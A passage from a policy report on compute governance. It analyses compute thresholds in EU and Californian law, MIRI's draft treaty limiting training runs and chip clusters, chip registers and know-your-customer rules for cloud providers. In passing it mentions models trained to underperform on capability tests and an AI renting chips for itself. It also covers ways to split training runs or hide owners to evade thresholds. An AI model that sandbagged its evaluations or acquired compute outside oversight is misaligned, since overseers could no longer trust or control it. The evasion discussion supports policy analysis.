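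California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for fine-tuning, but neither version of that test would have reached a small actor. According to a California Assembly analysis, the threshold in one version was 3×10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $57 million today. A later version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million.

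### The case against thresholds

After the veto of SB 1047, the policy writer Dean Ball set out several of the main objections to compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get the largest companies to talk to the government, but doubts that they can support anything more lasting, because the cost of compute falls. If the threshold stays where it is, it gradually covers start-ups and other small developers. If the government raises it, capable models will fall below it, because developers will meanwhile have learned to get the same capability from less compute. Ball notes that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

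Regulators could keep updating the threshold. The Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary. The Institute for Law & AI also discusses "effective compute", which would adjust the threshold for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

Governments have been slow to make these changes. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory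 threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had made no commitment, even though tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵. In California, legislators replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust who the law covers with yearly recommendations (California Assembly analysis of SB 53), so each change now needs a new vote.

How much Ball's objection matters depends on what a threshold is meant to find. A threshold that rises with the frontier works well for finding the most advanced models. The EU's definition suits this purpose, since "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. But a model that could help a beginner make a weapon could still do so after a better one comes out. At the nine-month doubling rate given earlier, a new model could match a 10²⁵ model from late 2023 with about 6×10²³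 FLOP, or $1.2 million of H100 time. A threshold that follows the frontier will miss the new model regardless of its capabilities.

Ball also warned that developers could split a training run across sites to hide its size. This is a bigger problem for rules on compute providers than for the laws in the table, which count a model's total compute wherever the chips are. A split run may be harder to detect, but the developer has the same obligations under those laws.

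### Distillation and thinking time

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that the law doesn't count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a student model's total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. It includes the compute used to generate private training examples, even discarded ones. Nobody has to count the compute used to generate public examples. Even for private examples, the amount is small. Generating a billion tokens with a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7×10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/44,000 of the compute used to train that teacher.

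A practical reason for this omission is that a student model's developer often cannot know how much compute it took to train a closed teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This would have applied to a well-funded competitor, but not to s1 or DeepScaleR. In the EU, the Commission can, as a fallback, designate any general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it would have to know about the model first.

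The compute used when a model runs is harder to account for. Reasoning models perform better with more of it, and Ball thought OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini would probably both have fallen outside SB 1047. A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute to run it. A law can't easily add this compute to the total, because the user decides how long the model works on each question and companies rarely publish the figures.

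The Institute for Law & AI reports that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. It suggests lowering thresholds to allow for this, and perhaps lowering them further for open models, which other people can keep improving. But dividing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by 5 to 30 gives a threshold between 3.3×10²³ and 2×10²⁴ FLOP. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model would exceed both figures, and Covenant-72B would exceed only the lower one. The adjustment would therefore impose the full set of systemic-risk duties on a ten-person non-profit, the kind of developer that thresholds are supposed to spare.

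Thresholds can also miss large companies. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, GPT-5, one of the best-known models of 2025, was below California's threshold.

### Small specialised models

The objection to compute thresholds is strongest in biology. The Institute for Law & AI describes how researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours, it generated tens of thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Such tools need very little compute compared with a leading language model.

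Biden's order tried to address this with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have used 20 times that amount of compute, but MarinDNA only about a hundredth of it. A threshold low enough to cover MarinDNA would reach projects that cost about $2,000, including much ordinary university research. The Institute adds that outsiders would struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and that legislators would have to decide how to treat mixed data.

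None of the current laws in the table fills this gap. The Commission's indicative test covers only models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. SB 53 applies only to models trained on broad data for general use. A model of genetic sequences falls outside both, however much compute is used to train it, unless it has much wider abilities.

### Other possible triggers

California's Department of Technology has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria, and each alternative does worse on at least one.

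A trigger based on capability tests would measure danger more directly than one based on compute. But a developer cannot run the tests until the model exists, and there is no standard set of tests. Small changes in a prompt can alter the score, and a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly. Testing an open-weight model properly also requires fine-tuning it for harm first. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends using compute to decide who must run the tests. This is sensible for large developers, but it leaves a dangerous model that took little compute untested unless a public institute chooses to test it.

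A spending threshold is easier to understand than a compute threshold, and SB 1047 combined the two. The bill covered a model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million at average market prices. As chips get cheaper, the same sum buys more compute, so the amount of compute needed to reach the spending threshold rises without a new vote. But prices can also rise, as they did in the winter of 2025–26, and they vary between providers. At list prices of $2 to $12 per H100-hour, $100 million buys between 1.2×10²⁵ and 7.2×10²⁵ FLOP. Using an average price reduces the uncertainty but leaves room for dispute about the average. Such a rule would at least count donated chips like Marin's at their market value.

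Company size is the simplest test, since revenue appears in a company's accounts. SB 53 uses revenue to decide who needs a safety framework, and this spares small businesses the heaviest duties. But revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, not whether its model is dangerous. A new laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors and train a frontier model while having almost no revenue. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

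### A flaw or the design?

Legislators meant to leave small actors out. SB 53's opening findings state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that these companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need more legislation. The Commission had similar reasons for raising its lower threshold and for sparing most of those who modify existing models. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making small changes should not face all of a developer's obligations.

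For models trained from scratch, this is still a reasonable choice. The general-purpose models that small actors train themselves are less capable than those anyone can download, and they have not clearly caused serious harm. The exception is biology, where a compute threshold is the wrong tool.

Thresholds also miss nearly everyone who modifies a model, and lowering them would not fix this. A threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $190 of computing, would cover many harmless hobbyists and students but still miss many of the people who remove a model's refusals or train an adapter on 20 photographs. Some proposed treaties would go further and forbid training above a set limit, but such a limit would also miss modifications this small.

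The more serious gap concerns large companies whose open-weight models fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about half the compute set by the EU threshold. The model was therefore not presumed to pose a systemic risk under the Act, and DeepSeek had no automatic duty to test what people could turn it into. Raising the threshold, as France and Germany want, would widen this gap. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would also exclude a model the size of Qwen3-Max, and the makers of the models that small actors most often modify could release them without first assessing the risks.

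## Could registering small clusters of chips enforce a limit?

The laws described so far let a developer that meets certain duties train a model of any size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants governments to forbid large training runs altogether and to monitor almost every group of chips that could carry one out. Its proposal would apply directly to many small actors.

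### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that if anyone anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome, which would apply to a start-up as much as to a superpower.

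The draft has four main limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can see the code and data.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

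Like legislators, Scher and colleagues base their limits on compute because nobody can test a model before it exists. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, so they left a wide margin and capped new models at about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The 10²² FLOP threshold is meant to be high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident.

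The draft also restricts research, including work on decentralised training and on more efficient algorithms. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative. They estimate that algorithms have recently become three times as efficient each year. If that continued, three years from now 16 chips could do what takes 432 today, and the limit on clusters would have to keep shrinking.

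Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the site. No government has adopted the draft, which acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist.

### What 16 chips can do

At the 40% of full speed assumed throughout, a cluster at the limit can perform:

16 × (1.44×10¹⁸) × 8,760 hours ≈ 2×10²³ FLOP a year

The table shows how long such a cluster would take to repeat some of the small actors' projects and how the draft would treat each one.

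| Project | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | 4.8×10¹⁹ | 2 hours | Allowed |
| MarinDNA | about 10²¹ | 2 days | Allowed |
| Agora's pooled run | 2.6×10²² | 47 days | Needs approval |
| Marin's Snowball | 1.2×10²³ | 7 months | Needs approval |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10²³ | 2.4 years | Needs approval |
| INTELLECT-3, a fine-tune | at most 1.1×10²⁴ | up to 5.5 years | Probably forbidden |
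| Marin 535B | 2.5×10²⁴ | 12 years | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with 8-bit numbers and chips working at 50% of full speed. On those assumptions, the cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. It could exceed the fine-tuning limit in about ten weeks.

The cluster limit makes it slow to train a large new model in secret, but it barely affects ordinary fine-tuning. The s1 team fine-tuned its model on exactly 16 H100s in 26 minutes. The fine-tuning attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would take about half an hour on the same hardware.

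In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit to its definition, so a cluster now also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition left a loophole for training across many small clusters. The agreement already prohibited such training, but inspectors would have struggled to prove it was happening.

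The new limit would affect people who only want to use a model. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so anyone running the whole model on their own chips would need a registered cluster and could run it only in a monitored facility.

### How many owners would have to register?

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI says this is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. But the draft counts chips in the same building together, so three research groups sharing a building could exceed the limit with one eight-chip server each.

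No one has published a count of the universities and firms above the limit, but Epoch AI's figure of 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide allows a very rough estimate. If 5% of them are outside the large AI and cloud companies, in clusters averaging 100, there are about 8,000 clusters. Shares of 2% and 10% would give about 3,000 and 16,000. These percentages and the average size are guesses, but the number of owners is probably in the thousands.

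It will also grow as chips improve. Eight B200s, the minimum for each participant in Covenant-72B, are equivalent to about 18 H100s. A single modern server can therefore exceed a limit that used to take at least three servers to exceed.

Scher and colleagues expect to find the largest data centres within days, but they expect finding every cluster of 16 to 100 chips to take two years. That conflicts with their treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to locate all of them. MIRI concedes that a 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

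### How enforcement would work

Under the draft, each country would keep a register of every covered cluster, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Even broken chips would stay under supervision until inspectors certified their destruction.

In 2026, governments can use customs data, export licences and manufacturers' sales records, but even together these do not form a register of chip owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a register as feasible in the near term. New chips would be easier to register than existing ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Smuggling makes existing chips harder to register. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than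 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for about 28,000 clusters of 16.

A register would reveal how much computing power each firm has, which is commercially sensitive, and the notice period would slow down second-hand sales. Small owners might also have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think this is acceptable because many people already rent computing power that way. But a hospital that bought chips to keep patient data on its own premises would lose much of the benefit of owning them.

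Location checks could show whether the register is accurate. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

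The H100 already has security hardware that could support such checks, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, could require them. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

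The Chip Security Act would do little to enforce a limit on small clusters. The March 2026 committee version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers only chips that are exported or already abroad, so it would not apply to an American university's chips. It also lets the Commerce Department choose other methods, such as periodic audits, instead of location signals. Negotiators were considering the bill for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Location estimates based on signal delay are also too imprecise to show whether two groups of chips are in the same building. Routine checks would still reveal roughly where every owner keeps their equipment, and foreign customers may not want to give an American authority that information.

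Time-limited operating licences would give governments much more control. Each chip would hold a digital certificate that an authority has to renew, and the chip would slow down or stop when the certificate expired. In one design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but no AI chip has a licensing system secure enough for a treaty. Developing one would take 18 months to four years. Most existing chips would never have it, and it would take another four years for enough new chips to come into use.

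Licences also create the most serious political problems, because whoever renews them could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone could withhold a licence, but nobody has worked out how that would work in detail. Countries that distrusted the arrangement would have a strong reason to buy chips from suppliers outside it.

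Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors already visit nuclear and chemical sites under other treaties, but no treaty gives them a right to enter AI facilities. The draft treaty allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, if the United States and China both agree. In a country with 1,000 small clusters, that averages at most one visit per cluster every 50 years, so inspectors would need good information about where to go. Visits could also expose trade secrets, private data or military work.

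Whistleblowers could supply some of that information. America's financial regulator, the SEC, pays people who report wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Nobody yet offers such rewards for reporting an illegal training run. The draft would add protection from retaliation and asylum for informants and their families.

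Rewarding people who report violations is probably the cheapest measure, and it works with chips people already own. But it relies on someone other than the offender knowing about the violation. A large secret project needs many technicians, any of whom could report it, while one person can run 16 chips alone. Rewards can also encourage false accusations against colleagues, so a programme would need a way to deal with them.

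### What unregistered hardware could add up to

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), MIRI researcher Robi Rahman tested whether the institute's proposal would work. Rahman estimated that pooled unregistered hardware could exceed thresholds of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP for about $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion, respectively.

These thresholds correspond to MIRI's limit, the EU's and California's. The study assumes a well-funded developer willing to train for up to two years, and its prices cover only the hardware. Only the first price is within a small actor's budget, and it would buy less training compute than went into DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download for free.

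The higher figures are much less certain. Rahman's formulas come from experiments on models of up to 16 billion parameters, with at most 16 copies training in parallel. Rahman extrapolates them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real run available to Rahman for comparison, used about half the compute of the lowest threshold and about 1/200 of the highest. Rahman also estimates that a model trained across small clusters with 10²⁶ FLOP would only match one trained efficiently in a single data centre with about 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

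Rahman also rated possible countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
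| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four, together with ordinary police and intelligence work such as examining suspicious purchases. The memory limit would raise the cost of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP by about half and require around five times as many sites, giving investigators more to find. MIRI had said in its April announcement that the limit would nearly double the cost.

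The high rating for registers depends on location checks that most chips do not yet perform, as Rahman acknowledges. Calling the burden "low" also seems too generous. That may be fair for a student with one graphics card, but not for a small firm that has to get permission before selling a server.

### Is it realistic to govern computing?

The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller would reject the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a misleading name for a global system of devices, networks, data and software. No clear line separates AI from the rest of computing, so a government that tries to control AI ends up trying to control nearly all computing. Mueller concludes that proposals to control AI tend to be unworkable, to concentrate power to an extraordinary degree, or both.

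MIRI's draft partly avoids this objection because it regulates large groups of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and leaves out home computers. But Scher and colleagues accept that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. To keep algorithms from reaching that point, they would restrict research and have governments interview AI researchers and track where they work. Governments can therefore regulate AI separately from other computing only if they also control what people study and publish, which supports Mueller's point about power.

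They reply that continuing on the current course would concentrate power even more, since a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument is more convincing to people who think superintelligence is likely and close. Someone who expects slower progress would be accepting a great deal of surveillance to prevent something that may not happen.

MIRI argues that an agreement does not need every country to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to rented computing could still deter and detect most attempts to violate it. Partial control can also make evasion more expensive without making it impossible, as the memory limit does. This argument is strong for training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars, where a 50% increase and a greater chance of discovery may put people off, but weak for fine-tuning, because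 a $100 job is still cheap at $150.

### Why published weights stay available

Registering chips does not take back models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open, and say it is not feasible to stop people using them. Their draft lets people keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP, enough to repeat the hobbyist's fine-tuning job about 2,000 times.

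The agreement would affect small actors mainly by limiting large companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot could no longer train stronger base models and give them away, so small groups would have to keep adapting the ones they already had. That could prevent some future harm, but it would also deprive everyone else of better models.

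## What would identity checks on compute customers achieve?

A chip register covers people who own hardware, but most small actors who need more than a gaming card rent chips by the hour. The rental company already has their payment details and a running count of the chips they use. Under a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, it would also have to find out who they are, as banks do to catch money launderers. Such a rule could help investigators trace a foreign hacker or notice a very large training run, but it would not reveal that a small actor was fine-tuning a model to do harm.

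### How a scheme would work

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government require identity checks for very large AI jobs. A compute provider would have to do five things:

1. Identify the customer and its owners. A company would supply proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the name, birth date, nationality and home address of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registries.
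2. Keep records of the checks and of each large job it accepted or refused.
3. Track how much computing each customer uses, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of a compute threshold.
4. Report customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined. Possible signs include unclear funding or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.
5. Refuse or cut off customers who fail the checks or whom the law bars.

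The main advantage of identity checks over controls on chip sales is that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot take back a chip that has left the country. Egan and Heim add that requiring a real legal person behind every account could prevent an AI system from renting chips for itself.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should have four roles. Record keepers help governments see who is developing AI, verifiers check what customers are doing, enforcers act against customers who break the rules, and securers protect AI systems and data centres. Identity checks do little for security, but security matters here because anyone who stole a closed model's weights could use them as freely as an open model's.

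The best-known proposal for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on compute, by Egan and Heim, was not meant to catch small actors. They suggested setting the first threshold at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. They deliberately left out less advanced models, even though some already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They argued that monitoring every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

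### What the provider can see

Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they know which chips a customer rented, how many, for how long and how the chips were linked. From this they can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. A customer who rents one H100 for 33 hours can do at most about 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. The hobbyist's fine-tune in the earlier example takes that long but uses only 4.8×10¹⁹ FLOP, because the chip works at 40% of full speed.

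The provider's total also includes failed attempts and experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. If the provider also assumes that the chips ran at full speed, a customer whose total reaches the threshold may have trained a model with only a tenth to a fifth of the threshold amount. The provider's figure is a good reason to ask the customer questions, but it cannot show whether a law based on a model's training compute applies.

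Heim and colleagues argue that providers can also use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to work out what type of job a customer is running, such as large-scale training or use of a finished model. One clue is the traffic between chips, but the hobbyist uses only one chip, so there is none to observe.

Compute providers normally cannot see a customer's code, data or model. They promise confidentiality in their contracts, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. They can ask what a job is for but will struggle to verify the answer. Fine-tuning a model to write better Romansh and fine-tuning it to stop refusing dangerous requests look the same on the bill if they take the same number of chip-hours.

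### The American rules

The first American attempt at identity checks on compute customers was meant to trace foreign hackers who launched attacks from rented American servers, not to regulate AI training. In 2021 President Trump signed executive order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American compute providers verify and record who opened accounts with them.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require cloud providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet, before opening an account. Providers would also have to log the IP address and time of each visit to the account, and keep the records for at least two years after the customer last used it. These requirements would also cover free trials. Providers would need written procedures for when to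 refuse, restrict or close an account if they could not establish who the customer was.

These identity checks have no compute threshold, so they would apply to a foreigner renting a small web server as well as to one training a model. A separate part of the proposal covers reports on the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and leaves the technical definition of those models to later rules.

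According to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), providers would have to certify their compliance every year, and the public could comment until 29 April 2024. The department had not finalised the rule by March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, one of the proposal's two legal bases, leaving only the 2021 order.

The proposal had probably still not taken effect by January 2026, since Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, drafted a bill that month ordering the department to do much the same thing. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make providers verify their foreign customers' identities and notify the intelligence agencies if a customer had ties to certain foreign entities. The duty to check identities would apply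 whatever the customer was doing, although the bill's title refers to training AI models.

On 12 January 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American chips over the internet as it controls exports of the chips themselves. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already introduced a version in the U.S. Senate, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House bill does not explicitly require identity checks, but it covers negligent as well as deliberate access, so providers would have good reason to check who their customers are. The Senate had not passed either version by mid-November.

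Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), current law generally forbids cloud companies from giving the government customers' content or records, and the bill would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) instead describes the bill as requiring identity checks, as does Moolenaar's own statement, but the official summary mentions only voluntary reports. Allowing these reports would still be useful, because knowing a suspicious customer's name achieves little if the provider may not pass it on.

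### The rule now in force

The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign company that could not legally buy a chip could therefore rent one. On 19 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the department narrowed this exception with a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Overseas data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to any company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. They must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

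Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per H100

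12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s could perform about 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Data centres already supplying more than this to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule makes ownership checks important, because a company's address is weak evidence of who controls it. Haslam (2026) reported in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* that one of the two companies had changed its name after the American government blacklisted its Chinese parent. These companies bought chips, but a customer could just as easily use a local subsidiary to rent them. Under a related rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, some licences for exporting chips to China require the recipient to run "rigorous" KYC checks, so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

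### What this means for an American at home

American hobbyists and criminals alike would face almost none of these requirements. The bills and the November rule concern foreign customers or companies tied to particular countries. The 2024 proposal would exempt an account once the provider established that the customer and all its main owners were "U.S. persons", which includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States.

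Americans would still notice the checks, because a provider has to work out which customers are American before it can exempt them. Under the proposal, providers would use reasonable diligence to check any customer's claim to be a U.S. person, and some might ask everyone for a passport or driving licence to be safe. But they would not have to keep the detailed records on Americans or monitor what they did.

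Other governments have not introduced identity checks aimed at AI training. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on people who develop, supply or use AI, and does not require companies that rent out chips to verify their customers. China has required real-name registration for many internet services since 2017, but that policy covers much more than AI training. Egan and Heim expected the British government to be particularly sensitive to the burden of a know-your-customer scheme.

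### Three customers

The 2024 proposal, the November rule and Egan and Heim's scheme would treat the following three customers very differently. The comparison uses a threshold of 2×10²⁵ FLOP for the scheme, which is roughly how much compute GPT-4 is thought to have needed for training.

The hobbyist rents one H100 for 33 hours to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model. The job uses about 1/400,000 of the threshold.

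The start-up rents 500 H100s for two months. These 720,000 chip-hours cost about $2 million at the October price and provide about 10²⁴ FLOP. Prime Intellect used a similar amount of compute for INTELLECT-3.

The third customer is a group that wants to use the full 2×10²⁵ FLOP and divides the work equally among five unrelated providers, each supplying about 630 H100s for six months. The whole run would cost $38 million, so the group is not a small actor. A small actor would have no need to divide its run, which would already be far below the threshold.

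| Trigger | Hobbyist | Start-up | Divided run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's threshold | No | No, at 5% of the threshold | Each provider sees 20% of the threshold, or 50% if it assumes full speed |
| 2024 proposal's identity check | Only if foreign | Only if the company or a main owner is foreign | Only if a customer or main owner is foreign |
| 2024 proposal's training report | No, the model is too small | Depends on a definition the department never set | Depends on the same definition and on who is foreign |
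| November 2026 rule | No | No, even if Chinese | No, if the providers' data centres are not linked |

Only the check on foreign customers might detect the hobbyist, and it would record a name and payment card but nothing about the model. The start-up is easier to notice, because a provider's sales staff would probably negotiate an order for 500 linked chips and check that the customer could pay. But no rule in the table would require them to report an American-owned start-up. A Chinese start-up that rented 500 of Nvidia's newer B200s instead of H100s would exceed the November rule's threshold, because each B200 counts as more than two H100s.

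Whether anyone notices the divided run depends on how the providers count computation. If they assume that the chips run at full speed, each provider counts exactly half the threshold, which triggers the first warning. Adding a sixth provider would bring each count below half, so no warning would go off.

A lower threshold would catch smaller customers, including harmless ones. If the threshold were about 2×10²⁴ FLOP, the start-up would trigger the 50% warning, but a project such as Marin would also be affected if it rented its chips. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. Since then, small companies and non-profits have begun to fall between the two, which would make it harder for a provider to tell frontier developers from other customers.

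### Splitting a run and hiding its owner

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to deposit smaller amounts at several banks or on different days. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in itself. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to split training runs in a similar way to stay below a limit, but none of the measures above specifically makes that a crime.

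The group in the example divides its work among sites that train at the same time, which wastes some compute. A patient group could avoid this loss by using one provider at a time, saving the model at the end of each rental and continuing elsewhere under another company's name. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the saved file is about 128 gigabytes, which a data-centre connection can send in minutes.

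Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. American competition law may restrict such cooperation between rivals, although regulators have said companies may share information about cyber threats. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or, if necessary, a new law.

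Comparing customer lists works only if the same customer appears under the same name. Someone who controls five shell companies will look like five customers unless the providers know who owns each one. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement that companies report their owners, which began in January 2024, would help, but the US Treasury dropped it for American companies in March 2025.

When a provider sells compute through a reseller, it knows the reseller but may know nothing about the people using the chips. The 2024 proposal would require American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran identity checks. The November rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it just by going through a middleman. But a reseller has little reason to investigate a profitable customer closely unless someone else checks its work.

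Identity checks are even harder to apply to peer-to-peer markets, where people rent out their own spare chips through a website. Under the proposal's definition, an American who rented out a gaming card this way might count as a provider and need a written identification programme, though a small one. Putting the duty on the website would make more sense, because it handles the payments. The proposal would not cover a site run from abroad unless the site resold an American provider's chips.

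Criminals can also take over someone else's account, and the provider's identity records then lead to the victim. The 2024 proposal would require providers to log internet addresses, which would help them notice if a customer in Ohio suddenly appeared to be working from another continent. The victim may also notice the bill, although a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on computing could easily miss a $100 fine-tune.

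None of these checks affects people who use their own chips. A top gaming card has about a fifth of an H100's speed, so in about a week it could do as many calculations as the hobbyist's job did in 33 hours. It has too little memory to retrain every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, but it can train an adapter. Offenders who make sexual images need even less computing power, because image adapters take only minutes to train.

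### What banks' experience suggests

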